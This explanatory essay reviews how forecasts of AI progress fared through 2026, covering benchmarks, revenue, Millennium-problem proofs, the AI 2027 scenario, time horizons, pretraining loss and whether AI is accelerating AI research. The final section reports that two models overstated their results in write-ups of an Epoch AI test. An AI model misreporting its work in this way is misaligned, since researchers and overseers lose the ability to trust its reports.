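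Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and both rose. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expertise. Because the ratings are partly OpenAI's decision, forecasters also had to predict how cautious the company would be. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could check the forecast for it.

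Most of the 421 respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they were far from typical. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. So we can't infer from the survey what AI researchers in general expected, let alone the public. But the revenue result is more striking because these respondents expected unusually fast progress and still put revenue at about half of what it turned out to be.

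The ranges participants gave show the same pattern. Participants could add an interval they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the intervals contained it, so they were slightly too wide. The figure was 70% for hacking tasks and only 58% for revenue.

### How large the revenue error was

The forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, but it multiplied by about 6.5. Because revenue compounds, the error is best measured with logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition.

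- Forecast growth: ln(16 ÷ 4.7) = 1.22
- Actual growth: ln(30.4 ÷ 4.7) = 1.87
- Ratio: 1.87 ÷ 1.22 = about 1.5

On this measure, revenue grew about one and a half times as fast as expected. Forecasters expected it to double about 1.8 times, and it doubled 2.7 times.

The starting figure was out of date, however. The organisers had used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Some of what looks like surprising growth in 2025 had therefore already happened. Many participants who explained their reasoning had assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Tripling $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion.

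- Forecast growth: ln(3) = 1.10
- Actual growth: ln(30.4 ÷ 6.4) = 1.56
- Ratio: 1.56 ÷ 1.10 = about 1.4

The tripling is a guess at what forecasters would have predicted with better information. If they had kept the 3.4-fold growth implied by their original answer, the ratio of actual to forecast growth would be about 1.3, and if they had predicted a doubling, it would be about 2.2. Growth exceeded the forecast in all three cases, but a fair part of the headline error came from the question rather than the forecasters.

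### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, is a better guide to informed opinion. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and a sample of the public. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), noted that nearly all of the panel's forecasts were for much less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

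In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, though between them they had solved three. Because each extra solution adds almost seven percentage points, ability probably rose less than the score did.

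The panel's forecast of time horizons also looks likely to be too low. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, experts expected the longest horizon at 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

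In October, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared its forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

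Todd also reported his own errors. His forecasts for programming and mathematics were more optimistic than most but still far too low, while his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He attributed the low forecasts partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last. He had often predicted progress midway between the old trend and the faster new one, but it followed the new one.

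An interim count like this is biased towards underestimates. If experts forecast a score of 14% for the end of 2026 and a model reaches 33% in January, we already know the forecast was too low. We can't tell that a forecast was too high until its deadline has passed, so any overestimates by the panel will show up later.

Some of the panel's questions will be hard to settle. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outdoes any software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. AI could easily do one of these things and not the others. One reader also objected that *Introducing LEAP* misreported what the survey had asked.

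The panellists have raised their estimates of AI's impact. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Over nine months, the average rating among superforecasters who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and among experts from 7.86 to 8.06.

### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest recorded errors in mathematics. FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. The best score in late 2024 was 2%, until OpenAI reported about 24% for o3 while the AI Digest survey was still open. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were too low if made before that announcement and slightly too high if made after it. Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best models reached 94% by September 2026.

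FrontierMath problems have known answers, and many people expected AI to take much longer to solve problems that nobody had solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, became the usual test. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of that kind, as VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported. The same organisers asked again in late 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* says the respondents had published at top AI venues. Todd reported that their median answer was about 2054, which was, if anything, later than the 2023 estimate, despite a year of rapid progress.

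The expert panel was less pessimistic. In 2025, its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, but only a 10% chance that it would do so by 2027.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presented a proof that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers' median date, 30 years ahead when they made the forecast, was therefore about 28 years too late.

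Even the people who ran the system were surprised. On 1 September, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all six open Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000, which worked for about 88 hours and used millions of dollars of computing. A forecaster who knew only what a single model could do in one session would have missed the effect of running thousands of agents together.

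Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted that the result was controversial, and The Pioneer described a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with help from AI. Buckmaster said OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about theirs. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute affects how much of the achievement belongs to OpenAI's system, but not the answer to the panel's question, which counted substantial help.

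Two months later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reported that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was therefore a joint achievement, unlike the Navier-Stokes proof, which came from OpenAI's system.

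Few people saw progress like this coming. Todd says Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was right. Marcus was not the only doubter; in the same month Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) cited evidence that improvements in AI had recently slowed. One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill if we found it by looking back for someone who was right. A fair test of Schmidt would score all his dated forecasts.

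Other fields may not bring surprises this large, because their results are often harder to check. A computer can check a proof automatically, which gives developers a clear signal for training and lets thousands of agents discard bad ideas without human help. A new drug has to go through trials, and no program can verify that a foreign policy will work.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The forecasts so far mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress, but one well-known scenario overestimated it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over the work of AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group included many quantitative predictions so that it could later compare the story with events.

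In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions its AI 2027 scenario had made for 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). For each prediction it estimated a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. It estimated the overall pace at about 0.65. At that pace, something the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 18 months. The rise to superintelligence, which the scenario spread over 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if nothing else changed.

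Individual predictions varied a good deal around the average. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's market valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI also sped up AI research less than the scenario had depicted, mainly because its writers had overestimated the speedup in early 2025. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

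The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group preferred 0.65 because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the result. The group also found that it had drawn one of its graphs wrongly. Progress in time horizons was 0.66 times as fast as the published graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as the underlying model implied.

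The forecasters were grading their own work, so it is reassuring that they reported falling short. A critic on the forum LessWrong raised a better objection in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*. The predictions for mid-2025 were made in April 2025, only a few months ahead, and even a sceptic would probably have got them about right. The scenario's bold claims are about 2027, so they have barely been tested.

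Later evidence puts AI progress closer to the scenario's pace. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

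AI has therefore advanced much faster than superforecasters and most AI researchers expected, but somewhat slower than *AI 2027* depicted. The scenario's writers had said that it ran faster than their median forecast, so the slower progress doesn't show that they overestimated AI by the same amount.

### What came later than promised

Company leaders have a worse record on dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small site that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September. One came true, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The site marked the other four as missed:

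- Hinton's forecast about radiologists
- Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

One in five is a low success rate, but the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Pass-or-fail grading also doesn't show how late something was. Claude did write more than 90% of the code at Anthropic, its developer, in September 2026, though this doesn't show that the rest of the software industry had got that far. Todd suggests correcting for delays, since what company leaders said would happen in six months has tended to take six to 18 months.

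AI's effects on the wider economy have lagged behind the technology. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect yet on GDP or total employment. This matches what he and most other forecasters expected, though it falls short of the grander promises made for AI. Companies have to buy a system, reorganise work around it and learn when to trust it before large effects appear in national statistics.

Public concern was also lower than forecast. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's main problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Some of those who gave the highest forecasts had expected job losses and safety fears to push the figure up sharply.

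### Why good scores can mislead

Benchmarks give clear answers to forecasting questions only until models approach the maximum score. If a model scores 94% on FrontierMath, its successor can score at most six points higher, however much more capable it is. The last few points may also be unreachable because some of a benchmark's questions are faulty. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified contain errors, so a forecast near 90% left almost no room for a higher score. A few forecasters predicted RE-Bench scores above the highest that seems possible, which suggests they extrapolated a trend without considering the maximum score.

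Percentages also distort progress at the low end of the scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks trivial by comparison. Todd says his forecasts were too low because he failed to appreciate this in early 2025.

The harder problem is that tests differ from real work. RE-Bench gives a model a tidy task with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many jobs at once and millions of lines of code. METR, the research organisation that built RE-Bench, ran a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools with experienced open-source programmers. The AI Futures Project reported that tasks took longer when the programmers could use AI.

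Results since then have been better for AI but vary widely. Lifland and colleagues cite a later METR study in which programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees estimated a fourfold speed-up on average, but they were guessing about their own company's product, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The true speed-up for programmers at the leading companies is probably between these estimates, but it's hard to say where.

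AI revenue was higher than both benchmarks and forecasters suggested. Revenue is a useful check because customers are spending real money, but it is an imperfect measure of usefulness too, since companies may be paying for trials that they later abandon.

### Whether accurate forecasters agree about the danger

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared the groups' forecasts of catastrophes by 2100. It found correlations close to zero between accuracy and those forecasts. People who had been right about benchmarks and hydrogen prices were about as worried about human extinction as people who had been wrong. The best short-term forecasters therefore didn't share a distinct view of long-term risk that we could adopt.

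The AI Digest survey similarly found that people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Two people can agree on next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. One may think that a model with 95% on every test is close to replacing a researcher, while the other thinks the tests leave out most of what a researcher does.

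The superforecasters' errors on AI are a reason to discount their forecasts of AI ability, but a much weaker reason to discount their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Those estimates also depend on how people and governments behave, which a mathematics benchmark doesn't test. With only 38 questions settled, the analysis could also have missed a modest link between forecasters' accuracy and their views on risk.

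More of the tournament's questions settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

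## Measuring whether progress is speeding up

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. It may have sped up after they made their forecasts, or they may have misjudged a steady pace. The difference matters for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because a steady trend is fairly easy to extend, but with an accelerating one, a small error in the rate soon moves the predicted arrival date by years.

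Telling the two apart requires a measure that still works after several years of progress. Most single benchmarks stop being useful before then because models reach the top score. Researchers have mainly used three measures that last longer: the length of the tasks a model can complete, a combined score from many benchmarks, and pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training.

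### The length of tasks

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, based it on a 50% success rate. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* divides the calculation into three steps:

1. Researchers time human experts on tasks that take from a few seconds to several hours or more.
2. They give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises.
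3. They find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or a stricter level such as 80%.

A simple version of the curve is P = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h), where t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. If h is eight hours, the model has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, a 33% chance on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a two-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only two hours, so a headline about "eight-hour tasks" would mislead anyone who needs reliable work. Real curves can be steeper or shallower.

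The method works only if the time a task takes people is a good predictor of how hard it is for models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a shorter account of the research, reported that it was. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, and rarely completed those that took more than about four hours. They seemed to have more trouble with long sequences of actions than with any single step.

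For years the horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024. In November, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about a work week for models such as GPT-6 Astra. To convert a doubling time into yearly growth, divide 12 by the number of months and raise 2 to that power:

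- Doubling every 7 months: 2^(12 ÷ 7) = about 3.3 times a year
- Doubling every 3.6 months: 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) = about 10 times a year

At the older rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 130 hours in a year. At the newer rate, it would grow to 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Even with a constant doubling time, the horizon grows by more hours each year than the year before, so the evidence of acceleration is the shorter doubling time.

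A horizon of a week doesn't mean a model could replace an employee for a week. An employee remembers last month's decisions, talks to colleagues and works out what needs doing. METR's original tasks were self-contained software and reasoning problems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart to suggest AI will soon replace much office work, although it measures software tasks. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive, so the latest version relies partly on estimates of how long they would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it skips some models.

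### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks on a single scale. When a benchmark becomes too easy, a new one can replace it, as long as some models have taken both.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains a method of this kind, used to build a similar index for mathematics. Each model has an ability, θ. Each question has a difficulty, b, and a number, a, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. If a is 1 and the model's ability is two units higher than the difficulty, the chance is 88%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match the recorded answers. The researchers set the scale so that Claude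 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150.

A single score hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. The index also omits anything that benchmarks don't measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on the index.

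Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 is the same amount of improvement as going from 150 to 160, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. If it isn't, a curve that bends upwards might only show that points become easier to gain. This is a serious problem for claims of gradual acceleration, since stretching or squeezing the scale can straighten a smooth curve. It is less serious for claims of a sudden change of pace, because to produce a sharp bend in October 2025, the scale itself would need a sharp bend at exactly the score that models had reached that month.

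### Predicting text

Pretraining loss involves no tasks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Each word (strictly, each word fragment) in a text the model hasn't seen gets a score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word coming next. The loss is the average score. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the scores are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.2, so the model was roughly as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely words.

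OpenAI's chief scientist wants the industry to use loss as a shared measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Loss measures how well that process is going. There is no obvious limit that models are about to reach, although nobody knows how low loss can go.

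Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but pointed out that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, lists figures that show how much this leaves out:

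| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored well below o3.

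Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress doesn't show up in loss. Among models with equal loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so the loss didn't reflect about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%). The share may differ at the leading companies, which train their models in other ways.

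Companies can also distort the figure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Such distortion matters most if governments or companies base limits on loss. For studying past progress, the larger problem is that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves.

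### Signs of a speed-up

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether four measures of progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in its own capability index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for older models and one for the reasoning models that arrived in 2024. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models.

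The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. Even so, the result fits a pattern, because the three measures that sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

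METR looked for the limits of this pattern in its November update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

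The November results show that the models' judgement was weak at the time, but to measure how fast it is improving, METR would need to test several generations of models on the same tasks. The results do limit what we can conclude from the tenfold yearly growth, since choosing what to study is a large part of research and no automatic check can determine whether the choice was good.

The sharpest change is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures OpenAI had published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The yearly fall in perplexity went from 2% to 14%. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power.

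A sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. So the old rate was very low for reasons that had little to do with how useful the models were becoming. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured loss. The sample of text was small, and it was all code, which recent models see more of in training. Ivanov found that code, web pages and other text gave much the same results for open-weight models, which makes the reliance on code less of a concern.

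### Inside Anthropic

Public data covers only the models that companies release. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but didn't use those models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The part of the evidence that outsiders can inspect is Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report how much the answer depends on the analysis:

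| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

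Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so a speed-up of 1.1 would be hard to exclude using the index alone. The team was more confident because of other evidence, which readers can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, and arguably good if faster progress is dangerous, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

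METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't explain the speed-up. It judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. That figure was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

The staff's own estimates were much more dramatic than the index. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the extra experiments will find nothing.

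The assessment also shows that the public may learn of a change late. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Using the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

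### What might have caused it

The measures changed pace at different times, which helps in choosing between explanations. The earlier figure for Anthropic's index in this table is the recent rate divided by 1.9.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Around 2024 |
| Anthropic's capability index | About 15 points a year | About 29 points a year | October 2025 |
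| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Down 0.022 a year | Down 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong thinks the first two changes may be the same event. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, the industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast, but nearly all of that speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning gave each company one increase in speed, and Anthropic's came later. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's change in 2024, because the agents of that time weren't good enough to help much.

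This explanation fits the public scores well, and part of it is compatible with METR's account, since METR also thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. The two accounts differ on what keeps Anthropic's pace high now. METR's evidence that AI became the main cause is redacted. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and shows that the data also fit a large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Scores from unreleased models make it unlikely that there was only a jump.

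Reinforcement learning can't directly explain the fall in OpenAI's loss, because loss is measured on models that haven't yet been through it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the fall may have come from a backlog of ordinary human research taking effect all at once, along with computing power that couldn't be used until that research was ready. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research.

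By a rough calculation, two years at the old rate and nine months at the new one give a total fall in loss of about 0.16. Spread evenly over the whole period, that is about 0.06 a year, or 2.7 times the old rate instead of seven. Even 2.7 may be too high, because the stalled years pulled down the old rate. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. No slowdown was visible by November, when OpenAI's newest internal model had a lower loss than any it had released.

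Computing power may also matter more than METR's 80% implies. METR ruled out growth in the computing used to train models, but researchers also need computing to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^0.55, or 1.46, which is less than half the increase. On this reasoning, AI's share of the speed-up falls below 50%. However, Tadepalli reasons from Anthropic's incentives, and a firm answer would need the company's actual figures.

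All of these are compatible with a more general sceptical view that technology advances in a series of S-shaped curves. A new method gives small gains at first, then large ones, then smaller ones again as it nears its limits. *METR Time Horizons* applies this to reinforcement learning. While reinforcement learning used a tiny share of companies' computing power, they could easily increase that amount tenfold. Once it uses a large share, the amount can grow only as fast as their total computing power, so the analysis forecast slower progress in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, no slowdown had appeared in the time horizon.

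Overlapping S-curves can produce steady or even accelerating growth for a long time, but only if people keep finding new methods. So the view doesn't predict a slowdown on any particular date. Epoch AI couldn't settle the question from the data, because several kinds of accelerating curve fitted its measures about equally well.

### How better AI could speed up AI research

If the next method comes from AI, progress could feed on itself, because better AI would do research that produces still better AI. If the first new generation took 12 months and each generation halved the time needed for the next, the generations would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and an unlimited number of them would fit into two years. Practical limits would break this pattern well before that, but the calculation shows why some forecasters think superintelligence could follow soon after AI takes over AI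 research.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, has worked out what Anthropic's doubled pace implies about the loop. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better software. If the two contribute equally and the growth of computing doesn't change, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. With other assumptions the figure is lower, and she uses two to three.
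2. Better software takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more. She arrives at roughly ten times the labour, with a lot of uncertainty.

Ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in a poll, but the poll is weak support. In an earlier, more cautious estimate, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that Anthropic's researchers had become more than twice as productive. He based this on an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic produced, assuming the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

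Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if ten times the labour only doubles the pace, as in her arithmetic, then limits on computing and the growing difficulty of finding ideas are already offsetting most of the extra effort.

A shortage of computing power could break the loop, because an experiment needs a certain amount of it however clever the researcher is. Suppose a new generation takes nine months of research and a three-month training run. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the whole process takes 3.9 months, about three times as fast as before. Even if the research were instant, the training run would still take three months. AI could also make training more efficient, or pick better experiments so that researchers need fewer of them. The most important unknown is probably how far ingenuity can replace computing power. In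 Tadepalli's equation it always can to some extent, because ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress even with no extra computing power. But if progress strictly requires experiments, extra labour eventually adds nothing.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

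The loop also needs AI that can come up with good ideas, and so far AI has mostly helped people carry out theirs. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested this in October 2026 by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They had already been exposed to the method, so the test couldn't show whether they would have come up with it themselves.

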